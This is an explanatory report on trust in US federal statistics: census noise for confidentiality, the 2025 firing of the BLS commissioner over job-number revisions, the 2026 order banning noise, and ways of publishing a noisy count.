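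They are less reliable on why the bureau withheld the noisy counts from Phillips. They attribute the decision to a fear of confusing the public, but the court record gives confidentiality as the reason. The fear of confusion that boyd and Sarathy describe came from lawyers and redistricting experts outside the bureau.

Bouk and boyd reach a similar conclusion about openness, and their history shows that the bureau had faced such a dispute before. For decades it published an estimate of how many people the census had missed, such as 1.4% in 1950, and the small figure reassured people that the count was sound. In the 1960s the courts began to require districts of equal population, and federal funding increasingly depended on census figures. The published error had not grown, but people now had something to gain by citing it. Cities and civil rights groups used the bureau's own estimates against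 it, and the lawsuits went on until the Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal to adjust the 1990 count.

In the 1920s, two professors sincerely disagreed about how to round fractions when dividing seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Congressmen whose states stood to lose seats used the disagreement as a reason to delay, and Congress never redistributed the seats after the 1920 census. By this precedent, opponents of a census figure need only show that experts disagree about it.

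### What the general public thought

All of this evidence concerns people who work with census data or campaign over it. boyd and Sarathy drew on 47 interviews and many meetings, attributed a view to a group only when they had at least three examples and few exceptions, and sent drafts to 54 of the people involved. Their study is good evidence of how the participants felt but weaker evidence of how common those feelings were, because people who attend meetings about disclosure avoidance care most, and boyd and Sarathy note that many data users stayed out of the dispute. They also did not interview Kenny's team, whose work they criticized. Abdu and colleagues relied on public documents, which rarely record the views of satisfied users, and the lawsuits show which arguments the plaintiffs' lawyers thought would win.

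None of these works cites a poll that asked the public about the noise. Most Americans have probably never heard of it, and national surveys of trust in government statistics could not separate its effect from that of the citizenship question or the pandemic.

There is slightly more evidence on whether noise affects people's willingness to answer the census, but it is only a worry that people expressed. At the 2019 workshop, organizers who encourage their communities to take part asked why they should bother if the data would be so noisy. The bureau, by contrast, has long expected confidentiality to encourage people to answer. In 1965 one of its officials compared breaking confidentiality to killing the goose that lays the golden egg, because people answer more fully and honestly when they believe nobody can trace their answers. Noise might therefore discourage people who want their community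 counted exactly and reassure people who fear exposure.

The 2020 response rate cannot show which effect is larger, because households answered during a pandemic and about a year before the bureau published any noisy counts from that census. The 2030 census would have been the first chance to find out, but the order of June 2026 banned the noise.

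## The dismissal of the head of US labor statistics after job revisions, 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) is the federal agency that publishes the official US figures on jobs and prices. On the morning of 1 August 2025, in a scheduled correction, it cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by 258,000 in total. Within hours, President Trump called the figures "rigged" and dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He was attacking a routine correction of errors, unlike critics of the census, who objected to errors that the Census Bureau had added on purpose.

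### How the bureau makes the payroll figure

The monthly payroll figure is the change in the number of nonfarm jobs, estimated from a survey of employers. In mid-2025 the bureau was asking about 121,000 businesses and government agencies, which had about a third of all nonfarm jobs, how many people they had paid in the pay period that included the 12th of the month. It publishes a first estimate about three weeks after that period, before some employers have answered. It publishes a second estimate a month later and a third a month after that, as more reports arrive. USAFacts' *What's up with changing job numbers?* shows that the share of employers who answer in time for the first estimate has fallen since 2015.

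The survey does not immediately cover new firms because the bureau adds them to its sample only twice a year. To make up for the missing jobs, the bureau first leaves out the losses at firms that have closed, which roughly offset the gains at firms that have opened. It then adds the remaining difference, which it forecasts with a model fitted to the previous five years. Such a model is likely to be least accurate when the economy changes direction.

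The bureau also removes the seasonal pattern. School payrolls, for example, fall by about 20% at the end of the spring term and rise again in the fall, which would hide other changes in those months. The bureau re-estimates the pattern every month from all the data it has and applies the result to the latest three months. A month's published figure can therefore change even if no employer has sent in a late report.

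Once a year, the bureau also replaces its March jobs estimate with a nearly complete count from the tax records that employers file for unemployment insurance. It has made this correction, called the benchmark revision, since 1935, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

### The May and June revisions

The table shows successive estimates of job growth from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' published record of revisions. On 1 August the bureau issued the third estimate for May, the second for June and the first for July.

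| Month in 2025 | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 139,000 | 144,000 | 19,000 |
| June | 147,000 | 14,000 | −13,000 |
| July | 73,000 | 79,000 | 72,000 |

The bureau also publishes the figures without seasonal adjustment, so the causes of the revisions can be separated. In slides on an earlier revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed the change in the unadjusted figures to late reports and the rest to the new seasonal pattern. By that method, late reports lowered the June figure by 154,000, and the new pattern raised it by 21,000. Of the 125,000 cut from the May figure, late reports account for only 28,000 and the new pattern for the other 97,000.

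The bureau's published margin of error for a monthly change was plus or minus 136,000, with 90% confidence. The range was therefore 11,000 to 283,000 around the first estimate for June, and 3,000 to 275,000 around the first for May. Both revised figures published on 1 August were just inside these ranges. This was to be expected, because a revised estimate uses most of the same answers as the first, while the margin describes how far an estimate may be from a count of every employer. In September the bureau cut June again, to a loss of 13,000 jobs, which was outside the range.

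The Bureau of Labor Statistics called the revisions "larger than normal" in the release itself, *The Employment Situation* (2025). Since 2003, the average gap between a month's first and third estimates, in either direction, has been 51,000, and June's reached 160,000. The San Francisco Fed's *Update on Payroll Employment Gains Data Revisions* (2025) compared June's first downward revision with revisions since 1964 and found that one so large has about a 1 in 14 chance of occurring in any month, or a little less than once a year. The bank's economists concluded that the data had not become less reliable. Two large downward revisions in one release are rarer, and together these were the largest since the spring of 2020, according to the bureau's records.

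### The accusation

In the posts announcing the dismissal, Trump wrote that the numbers "were rigged in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. Wealth Professional's *Trump says the jobs data was "rigged"* reported that he also claimed McEntarfer, a Biden nominee, had "faked the Jobs Numbers before the Election" to help Kamala Harris. He offered no evidence of manipulation, but ElliottWaveTrader's *Why The Jobs Report Is Always "Wrong"* reproduces a post in which he pointed to two earlier revisions, of 818,000 and 112,000 jobs, and wrote, "No one can be that wrong?"

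Both revisions happened, but their timing counts against Trump's claim, because an official trying to help Harris would have had good reason to hold them back until after the election. The bureau announced the 818,000 cut on 21 August 2024, eleven weeks before the vote. This was a preliminary figure for the annual benchmark, which the bureau later reduced to 598,000. It published the 112,000 cut to the August and September estimates four days before the vote, in a report that also put October's job gain at only 12,000.

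Bias would also show up as revisions that mostly go one way. A Bureau of Labor Statistics page archived in 2008 recommended checking the average revision for this reason. Since 2003 the average revision has been an increase of 8,000 jobs, close to zero. In 2021, Biden's first year, the bureau revised its first estimates up by an average of 159,000, so the early figures had made his record look worse than it was. It revised all its estimates for the first six months of 2025 down, by an average of 81,000. Economists cited in Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Administration Is Laying the Groundwork for a Full Takeover* (2025) said that large revisions often accompany a turn in the economy, partly because struggling small firms may respond late to the bureau's survey.

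The downward revisions continued after McEntarfer's dismissal. Under the acting head, William Wiatrowski, a longtime bureau official, the bureau lowered its June jobs figure a second time and revised its August figure from a gain of 22,000 to a loss of 26,000. If McEntarfer had been lowering the figures to embarrass the president, the downward revisions should have stopped when she left.

The commissioner also had little opportunity to rig the figures. According to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025), the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before publication. William Beach, who ran the bureau during Trump's first term, told Talking Points Memo that its safeguards were "so impenetrable that you can't do it".

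### The case for better figures

Some of the criticism was about accuracy rather than honesty. Stephen Miran, then Trump's top economic adviser, said the bureau needed to "get those revision numbers down" and suggested delaying the report by up to two weeks so that more employers could respond. E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation whom Trump chose to replace McEntarfer, had proposed suspending the monthly report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected that idea, and the White House withdrew Antoni's nomination at the end of September.

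Miran's delay would have brought in some of the late reports that lowered the June figure, but it would have done little for the May figure, where most of the change came from the seasonal pattern. The size of revisions is also a poor target, because an agency could bring it to zero by never correcting anything. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains on its *Revisions* page that it publishes early because users want the earliest possible look at the labor market. A central bank deciding on interest rates may prefer a rough figure now to a better one in two weeks.

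The annual correction of February 2026 gave a stronger reason for reform. The bureau lowered its count of jobs in March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5%, compared with an average correction of 0.2% over the previous ten years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics* page. The monthly reports had therefore overstated growth by about 72,000 jobs a month for a year. Ten of those twelve months were before Trump took office, so he was right that job growth late in Biden's term had looked better than it was. The correction does not show that the error was deliberate, and the bureau found and published it itself. By then the bureau had also changed its model of opening and closing firms to use current survey answers as well as past records, according to its *Employment Situation Technical Note*.

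Statisticians who defended the bureau also wanted improvements. In December 2025 the American Statistical Association published a report on the strains across the 13 main federal statistical agencies, with nine recommendations (American Statistical Association's *New Report Documents Challenges Facing Federal Statistical System, Offers Roadmap for Strengthening* (2025)). The association had earlier found that the bureau's funding fell by about 18% after inflation between 2009 and 2024. The administration had complained about the revisions, but it had also proposed cutting the bureau's budget by another $56 million, which would make it harder to collect late survey responses.

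### "Independence is a nonsense"

Less than two weeks after the dismissal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to staff of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, both in his department. He had no authority over the BLS, which belongs to the Labor Department. Asked about the importance of statistical independence, he told them to get the right answer and added, "So independence is a nonsense. Okay, accuracy is the only word that matters." Government Executive's *After firing of BLS chief, Lutnick tells federal statisticians that independence is* (2025) quotes the remarks from a recording. He also said that nobody could be allowed to twist the statistics, and that anyone who preferred a particular result was working for the wrong bureau.

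In context, Lutnick was not asking for favorable numbers, but he wrongly treated independence and accuracy as alternatives. Paul Schroeder, who directs a council of professional associations that use federal statistics, replied that independence in this field means freedom from political bias, and that losing it would "harm the accuracy" of the data. Outsiders can rarely check a jobs figure themselves, so they believe it partly because nobody with an interest in the result could change it. A president who dismisses a commissioner after a bad report weakens that reason, even if every later figure is correct.

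Robert Santos, who led the Census Bureau until early 2025, pointed out that a 2018 law on the use of evidence in government protects the independence of statistical work. The law did not prevent McEntarfer's dismissal in the second year of her four-year term. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, has since introduced a bill on the integrity and independence of statistical agencies, according to The Census Project (2025), a group that follows census policy.

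### Trust before and after

YouGov (2025) asked 1,635 Americans on 9–11 August whether the dismissal was justified, after quoting Trump's claim that the numbers "were rigged". Only 18% said yes, 36% said no and 46% were unsure. Among Democrats, 64% called it unjustified and 3% justified. Among Republicans, 38% called it justified and 9% unjustified, so about half were unsure.

The most useful surveys of trust used the same question before and after the dismissal. For the American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025), the research organization NORC asked about 1,100 people in each survey whether they personally "tend to trust federal statistics or tend not to trust them". The table shows the percentage who tended to trust them. Each party's figures include people who lean toward it.

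| Survey dates, 2025 | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26–30 June | 57 | 69 | 46 | 47 |
| 21–25 August | 55 | 65 | 40 | 53 |
| 25–29 September | 52 | 63 | 39 | 46 |

All of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. A survey that ended four days before the dismissal also included a separate question on whether federal statistics are "generally accurate". Agreement was 40% in June, 36% in that survey, 39% in late August and 32% in late September. The fall from June to late September is statistically significant, but it doesn't coincide with the dismissal.

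In later polls, about half of respondents still trusted federal statistics. In September 2026, 51% tended to trust them, according to the American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics*. The association has revised its June 2025 figure from 57% to 55%, and does not consider the drop from 55% to 51% statistically significant. The polling firm SSRS (2026) asked a similar question and did find a decline, from 53% in June 2025 to 47% in March 2026. Trust among independents fell from 47% to 39%. In 2026, trust was similar among Republicans (53%) and Democrats (50%).

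Questions about economic data show a much larger change by party. In March 2025, 54% of Democrats told YouGov that they completely or somewhat trusted the federal government's data about the economy. By February 2026 only 22% did, compared with 67% of Republicans. Trust often depends on which party holds the presidency. YouGov's *46% of Democrats think most or all government statistics are reliable* describes how Republicans came to believe unemployment figures during Trump's first term that they had rejected under Barack Obama. But a change of president cannot explain all of the drop among Democrats, because Trump was already in office in March 2025. The dismissal is a plausible cause, as are staff cuts and a government shutdown that delayed the autumn's job reports.

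Public opinion of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hardly changed. In YouGov's surveys, 33% of Americans rated it trustworthy and 17% untrustworthy in March 2025, compared with 30% and 21% in February 2026. The 2026 figures were close to those from April 2022, which were 31% and 22%. About half the respondents in 2026 chose neither or didn't know, so many people who distrust "the government's" data may have no opinion of the agency that produces it.

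The large loss of trust was among Democrats, most of whom called the dismissal unjustified. This differs from the pattern expected from party cues, in which an attack lowers trust among the attacker's own supporters. Democrats had more reason to worry about who would oversee future figures than to doubt the old ones.

### Openness that few readers saw

The bureau was attacked even though it had disclosed almost everything a critic could complain about. Its releases stated the margin of error and marked recent estimates as preliminary, its website listed every monthly revision since 1979, and the release of 1 August gave the date of the next annual correction.

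Much of that openness was in places few people read. The release opened with the statement that employment had "changed little in July (+73,000)", without a range. The margin of 136,000 came after the tables, in the answers to common questions and in a technical note. A trained reader knew that "changed little" meant a gain too small to distinguish from zero, but most people heard only the number. In the experiments on changed forecasts, a range protected trust, though everyone there had read it before the bad news came.

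The case is therefore evidence against relying on technical notes, but it doesn't show what effect a range in the headline would have had. If the bureau had printed the range beside June's initial figure of 147,000 jobs, it could have pointed out, at least until September, that the revised figure of 14,000 fell within it. That would have helped against a charge of incompetence but not much against a charge of fraud, because a margin of error can't show whether anyone manipulated the figures.

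## The 2026 order banning noise in US census statistics

The Commerce Department's Administrative Order 216-26, which took effect on 4 June 2026, bans noise from all new statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publish. The Census Bureau had added noise to its 2020 counts to protect confidentiality. The order's stated aim is accuracy, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told federal statisticians in August 2025 was the only word that mattered.

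### The text of the order

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) defines three kinds of method. Noise infusion means modifying a dataset "by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". Coarsening means publishing less detail, for example by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. Suppression means redacting values. The two agencies may not use noise and must prefer coarsening for every product. They may suppress a figure only as a last resort, when a law forbids coarsening or when coarsening would "substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of the product. The order exempts data that the agencies share with each other or with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and work done for paying clients that uses no confidential data.

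The order does not explain why noise conflicts with the department's aims. It commits the department to balancing accuracy, confidentiality, objectivity and relevance "for each statistical product", but bans noise in all of them regardless of that balance.

The order leaves existing law in force, including Title 13, the census confidentiality law. Before each product's release, the heads of the two agencies must work with the department's lawyers to evaluate which laws apply to it. According to the order, the laws protecting census and BEA data require different levels of protection, so the lawyers could accept less protection for some products. But George Cook, the Census Bureau's acting director, has said that the bureau's reading of Title 13 has not changed, and that the law forbids publishing tables from which someone could rebuild and identify people's records. The bureau therefore has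 to meet the same duty with fewer methods. Michael Hawes, a bureau statistician, told a meeting in August that consequences were unavoidable.

In Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), health policy researchers object that the order took effect without public comment and overrode the agencies' technical experts, which they believe is unprecedented. According to the Census Bureau's blog post *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the department developed the policy with technical guidance from the bureau.

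### The reasons officials gave

The Census Bureau says in its blog post that the noise raised concerns that its statistics had become less accurate and less trustworthy. Commerce Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer said the order favored coarsening "to maintain public confidence in our data", according to Puresource News.

Cook and his deputy, Michael Lachanski, gave a fuller account on 2 August at the Joint Statistical Meetings, a conference of statisticians in Boston. The under secretary whose office worked on the policy did not attend. Two reports of the session agree on most points. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *Standard Deviations*, write as data users critical of the order, while Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, heads the Data Foundation, which presents itself as a neutral forum. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the officials saw the order as a way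 to maintain public trust, because noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain. They also said that the White House budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about noise. The officials supported this reasoning with anecdotes but no research, and Hart mentions no research either.

Noise is hard to explain, and many people who use census data ended up distrusting the bureau after it spent years trying. Whether noise lowered the general public's trust is unknown, because the officials cited no survey on it. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which a printed range barely changed trust in the source. The noise most clearly damaged the confidence of data users, yet many of them now oppose the ban.

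Hawes also defended the order by telling the meeting that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "is inherently a policy decision", which would make it a matter for accountable officials. Hart agrees, and points out that bureau staff had long presented the size of the privacy-loss budget as a technical matter when it was a choice about how much risk to accept. The 2020 budget supports Hart's point, since the bureau raised it several times to meet accuracy targets.

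At least three members of the audience replied that giving priority to accuracy is a policy choice, but that choosing the method is a technical one. This reply is persuasive because a policy decision in Hawes's sense would set a minimum accuracy or a maximum risk and let statisticians find the best way to meet it. The order dictates the methods and sets no target for accuracy or risk.

### Which methods the ban covers

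The order's definition of noise does not obviously include swapping, which adds no random values to the records. But Lachanski told the meeting that the bureau and most of the research literature had classed swapping as noise infusion for perhaps 20 years, and that it changes the values in protected records. The bureau therefore bans swapping too, so it can use neither its 2020 method nor the one it relied on from 1990 to 2010.

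The bureau also bans using *synthetic data*, artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones, as the final protection for a published product. Staff may still use synthetic data to test code or fill in missing answers.

Some random methods remain legal. In random subsampling, an agency uses only a randomly chosen part of its records. In *probabilistic rounding*, chance decides whether a figure is rounded up or down. A count of 4 would become 10 four times in ten and 0 six times in ten, so it would average 4. The bureau allows these methods because they leave the underlying records intact. But it excludes probabilistic rounding from the 2030 census, and one of its committees must approve each use elsewhere.

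The distinction is narrow, because in 2020 the bureau also added its noise to counts rather than to anyone's record. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted adds that sampling and filling in missing answers also introduce random error. Few people would call a survey inaccurate just because it uses either method.

The ban covers only work that the bureau officially publishes. A bureau economist can still present a noisy table at a conference, with a disclaimer that the views are her own.

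### Five blocks with nineteen people

A small example shows what an agency gains and loses by giving up noise. Suppose five neighboring blocks have 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4 residents, 19 in total. The table shows what readers would see if the agency rounded each count to the nearest ten, withheld every count below 5, or added noise with a standard deviation of 5. The noise shown is one possible draw. PRB's online *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer* lets readers compare protection methods on a similar made-up table.

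| Method | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| Rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppression | withheld | withheld | withheld | withheld | withheld | unknown |
| Noise | 10 | −3 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 21 |
| Noise, negative counts raised to zero | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 24 |

Rounding does better than noise for any single block. It is never off by more than 5, and a reader who knows the rule can be certain that a block marked 0 has 0 to 4 residents. The noise makes the second block's count wrong by 7, and a reader can only say that each count is probably within 10 of the truth.

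But all five rounding errors are in the same direction, so the rounded sum leaves out all 19 people. The errors from noise partly cancel, so the noisy sum is only 2 too high. This draw was lucky, because with this much noise the sum of five blocks is off by about 9 on average, and its 95% range of plus or minus 22 is wider than the population.

Noise has the advantage in larger areas. A thousand blocks like these would have 3,800 residents. Their rounded counts would still add up to zero, and a reader could conclude only that the total was between 0 and 4,000. The sum of the noisy counts would be within about 310 of the true total 95% of the time. The range from rounding grows in proportion to the number of blocks, much faster than the range from noise.

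Noise keeps this advantage only if the agency leaves the negative counts in, which the Census Bureau did not do in 2020. Raising them to zero adds about 0.65 people to the average block of this size. Over a thousand blocks, that adds about 650 people, roughly twice the margin of error from the noise.

An agency that rounds could also publish the thousand-block total separately, as 3,800. Rounding therefore does little harm to a county total that the agency publishes itself. It mainly harms people who add up small areas to get totals for larger ones they define themselves, such as school districts. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), a briefing by an association of data users, claims that newer methods are in many cases more accurate than rounding. This is true of such sums, but often not of single published counts.

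Publishing the totals also weakens the protection. If the five blocks each show 0 and the group of five shows 20, a reader knows that each block has at most 4 people and that the five together have at least 15, an average of at least 3 per block. Suppression has a similar weakness. If the agency withheld only the block of 3 and printed the other four counts and the total of 19, anyone could find the missing number by subtraction, so the agency would have to withhold a second block as well.

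Ted's main objection to the ban rests on this kind of reasoning. Without noise, every published figure gives someone trying to reconstruct people's records an equation or a limit that certainly holds, whereas noise makes each one only probably true. The bureau's simulated attack worked on the 2010 tables despite swapping. Equally detailed tables with neither swapping nor noise would be even easier to attack, so the 2030 tables will need to be much coarser or fewer.

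The example also shows that some permitted methods produce errors similar in size to those of the banned one. Probabilistic rounding to the nearest ten gives a count of 4 an error with a standard deviation of 4.9, almost the same as the noise in the table. Over a thousand blocks, the sum would be within about 300 of the true total 95% of the time.

### Errors that readers can see

The officials in Boston argued that users can see coarsening and suppression more easily than noise, and so can allow for their effects. This is the best argument for the order. Users can see that a blank cell is missing data and that "20 to 29" is a range, but a noisy count of 10 looks exact, and courts and legislatures have treated such counts as exact.

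The argument is weaker for unlabeled rounding. Readers can mistake five zeros in a table for five empty blocks unless a note beside them explains the rule.

Even when an error is visible, readers cannot always measure it. A reader who knows the rounding rule can work out a range that is sure to contain each block's true count, but the range for a sum of many blocks is too wide to use. If the agency withheld a figure because it was under 5, the range is 0 to 4. If it withheld the figure only to protect another figure, the reader may have no useful range at all. With added noise, the agency can state a range for the error in a single count or a sum, provided it has not altered the counts afterward.

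In 2020 the bureau lost most of this benefit through post-processing, and its large privacy-loss budget left the formal privacy guarantee weak. Supporters of the order can argue that data users put up with the noise for little benefit. The best reply is that the noise did stop the simulated attack on the most exposed people, and that the bureau could have fixed the main faults without a ban by publishing the noisy counts from before post-processing, along with their error.

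Cook told the meeting that the order was a "fairly blunt statement" that the bureau would publish "more or less what it's collected". That aim is appealing only for figures that the bureau still publishes. Readers learn nothing from a withheld figure except why it was withheld, and the order requires the bureau to publish less detail before it considers anything else.

### Who would lose data

Small places could lose the most, because coarsening and suppression remove detail where there are few people. The data users' association notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and that school planners who need the number of children at each age may get only five- or ten-year age groups. NC OSBM (2026), the North Carolina state budget office, has warned local governments that community data may become less timely, detailed and useful.

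Researchers can apply to use the confidential records in secure federal data centers, but they need special permission and a confidentiality agreement. A rural county may have no center nearby and no staff to send to one. The association also reports that even critics of the 2020 method have deep concerns about the order. They wanted more accurate local data, and the order may leave them with less data of any kind.

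Opponents also argue that the order itself undermines public confidence. Privacy advocates argue that people answer the census because they believe their answers will stay confidential, one of their main points on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. 404 Media quotes the argument that people answer surveys partly because the results benefit their community, so publishing less also weakens trust. Both arguments are plausible, but like the department's claim about confidence, they are based on reasoning rather than on measurements of how people react to each method.

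Some critics suspect a political motive. Ted suggests that the government may want data that could identify people so that it can draw favorable voting districts, or may want to stop researchers from showing disparities between groups. He admits that he does not know, and the two motives would call for opposite policies. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* treats the order as a victory for activists, but acknowledges that the 2020 method had drawn good-faith criticism from experts.

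### The first releases under the order

The order's first big test was the American Community Survey, the bureau's large yearly survey of income, housing, schooling and other subjects. In the three previous years the bureau had published the one-year results in the first half of September. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) left the release date for the 2025 results open while it looked for methods that complied with the order. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, protested the delay in a letter to Lutnick.

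The bureau released the results on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. For CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), analysts in Connecticut checked a sample of tables with small counts against the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that the bureau had published less. This is evidence against Ted's prediction that new releases would be either useless or "incredibly unsafe", but the analysts did not check whether anyone could identify the respondents. The one-year tables were also the easiest test, because they cover only places with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few tables.

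The five-year estimates will be a harder test, because they pool five years of answers to cover much smaller places. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to publish the 2021–2025 estimates in January 2027. Only one of those five years falls under the new rules, and the other four still contain noise. The bureau expects the first five-year file without any noise to be the one for 2029, so any loss of local detail may appear gradually.

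The effects on business statistics vary more. The bureau already protects most of its main economic indicators by suppression, so the order will hardly affect them. The Quarterly Financial Report, which used noise, will go back to suppression. County Business Patterns, which describes local firms and jobs, has long relied on noise, and the bureau is still looking for an alternative. If a county has only one large factory, a table of jobs by industry reveals that firm's payroll numbers unless the bureau alters, groups or withholds them.

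The bureau will keep noise in one set of employment statistics, which it builds from state unemployment insurance records, until it has renegotiated its agreements with the states that share those records. About a dozen of those agreements require noise. BEA acted sooner, and on 10 June, six days after the order, it published its report on new foreign investment without the noise it would otherwise have used.

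### Plans for the 2030 census

The order disrupted the plans for 2030 most, because the bureau had based them on adding noise. The bureau's page announcing its research for 2030 now opens with a notice that the information is out of date. According to Georgetown CCF's *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), the last redistricting data without noise or swapping came from the 1980 census. Those data had much less detail on race and ethnicity and on small areas, and no separate count of people of voting age. Officials cited the same precedent in Boston, and Jarosz and colleagues infer from it that the 2030 redistricting tables will be less detailed than those for 2020.

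The bureau plans to release test data in mid-2027 and use public comments to make decisions in 2028. The test data will include a simulated version of the unprotected records, so outsiders can measure how much error each method adds, which they could not do accurately with the test files for 2020.

The order may also affect which questions the bureau asks. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked documents on the 2030 plans cite it as a reason to stop collecting race, ethnicity and sexual orientation on the main census form. They call this a pretext. The reasoning has some logic, since an agency need not protect answers it never collects, but the bureau would then have no tables on these subjects when it could have published less detailed ones.

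Hardy (2026), in *Counted*, lists three other proposals that the White House budget office was reviewing in the autumn: treating noncitizens as nonresidents, reversing standards for collecting race and ethnicity, and adding a citizenship question. The public had until 13 October to comment. If people avoid a census that asks about citizenship, the resulting error could be far larger than the noise, and no method of disclosure avoidance could remove it.

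### The courts and Congress

While the Commerce Department was preparing to ban noise, it was fighting a lawsuit against the 2020 method. America First Legal, a group that Trump's adviser Stephen Miller co-founded, had sued in September 2025 on behalf of Florida Republicans. The plaintiffs' *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses the bureau of having "counted imaginary people instead of real Americans". According to Beecher Local, the plaintiffs claimed that noise and the bureau's estimates for people in places such as dormitories had deprived Florida of two seats in the House of Representatives.

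Noise cannot have reduced Florida's House seats, because the bureau added no noise to state populations. The complaint about imaginary people has more basis, since the method put people on some blocks where nobody lived.

A three-judge panel dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late, and the plaintiffs filed again that month. In March, government lawyers filed the *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2026), again arguing that the deadline had passed. The case was still open in mid-June. By then, the order had banned noise in future data, as opponents of noise wanted, but had left the 2020 results unchanged.

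Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, has introduced the COUNT Act, which would add a citizenship question to the census and end the bureau's use of differential privacy. A statute would last longer than the order, which a later commerce secretary could withdraw. The next president takes office in January 2029, more than a year before census day, but by then the bureau expects to have made its main decisions on protecting the 2030 data.

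## Ways to publish a noisy count, and what the evidence predicts for each

The US Census Bureau may no longer add noise to its statistics, but some other statistical offices still alter their census counts at random. These offices have to decide what to publish. Suppose an agency counts the children on a town's census forms, adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 8, and gets 412. A figure made this way is within 16 of the count on the forms about 95% of the time, which gives a range of 396 to 428.

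### Four versions of one figure

The agency could print "412" alone, "412 (range 396 to 428)", 412 with a sentence saying that the figure is uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower, or "about 400" with no explanation. The table shows the predicted change in trust for each version compared with the bare number, in standard deviations, based on the British experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. The prediction for "about 400" comes from their migration experiment, in which some readers saw the word "around" before the figure.

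| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| 412 | comparison | comparison |
| 412 (range 396 to 428) | −0.15 | −0.03, could be chance |
| 412, "some uncertainty" | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| About 400 | no clear change | no clear change |

The bare number keeps the most trust on the day of release but loses trust later if people learn that the agency knew it was inexact. In the vaccine trial by Batteux and colleagues, people who had heard a confident figure ended up trusting the announcer less than people who had heard a range, though an agency that only prints 412 claims less certainty than that announcer did. Noise can also show up without any announcement. Suppose the agency publishes the figure every year and next year's is 398. The standard deviation of the difference between two noisy figures is about 11, so a gap of 14 or more would appear about one time in five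 even if the number of children had not changed. The local newspaper would report a fall, and the following year's figure might show an equally false recovery.

The range reduces trust only slightly, and it is fairly similar to the ranges tested in the experiments. It extends about 4% either side of the estimate, much like the range around the unemployment figure that British readers saw. It should also be more reliable than most ranges, because an agency that sets the noise itself knows that its ranges will contain the original count in about 95 of every 100 towns, provided it does not adjust the figures afterward.

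The wording of the range still matters, because the noise is only one source of error. If the census missed 5% of the town's children, about 434 live there, which is outside the range. The agency can truthfully say that the census counted between 396 and 428 children, but not that between 396 and 428 children live in the town.

The vague caveat lowers trust the most. A randomly chosen reader of the caveat would trust the number less than a randomly chosen reader of the bare figure about 65 times in 100. The loss was smaller in the 12-country study of 2020, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the caveat never earned more trust than the range. It also doesn't show how far off the number could be. A school planner who puts 25 children in each class needs 16 classes for 396 children, 17 for 412 and 18 for 428. With the range, she knows to keep a room in reserve, while "somewhat higher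 or lower" could mean one extra class or five.

The evidence on "about 400" is the weakest, because the migration experiment did not round its figure. Its readers seemed not to notice the word "around". Readers may notice a round number more, but they would probably take "about 400" to mean anything from 350 to 450, a much wider range than the real one. Rounding also produces sudden jumps. If the agency rounds its noisy figures to the nearest hundred, a town whose forms list 448 children could appear as 400 one year and 500 the next.

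### An error that the publisher chose

In all of the experiments behind these predictions, the publisher had no better figure to offer, because nobody knew exactly how many people were unemployed or how many tigers were left. An agency that adds noise has a better figure and has decided not to publish it. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, which Census Bureau staff helped to write, accurately describes the method as introducing "controlled amounts of deliberate error or noise" into the tables, and opponents of the method could quote that description word for word.

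The two explanations for why a range protects trust lead to different predictions for a noisy count. If readers value competence, noise should do well, since no publisher knows its error better than one that created it. If they value candor, the prediction is less clear. A forecaster who admitted doubt can blame the evidence when the number turns out wrong, but an agency that added noise is responsible for the error. The agency can say it was protecting the people it counted, a reason the forecaster lacks, but readers might accept this or take it as an excuse.

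A charge of tampering would also be hard to disprove. The agency can't publish the random amount it added to the town's count, because anyone could subtract it and recover the original. It can publish its code and the scale of the noise. It can also let outsiders sworn to keep the records confidential check whether the errors average zero and don't favor one party's towns, but readers would then have to trust those outsiders.

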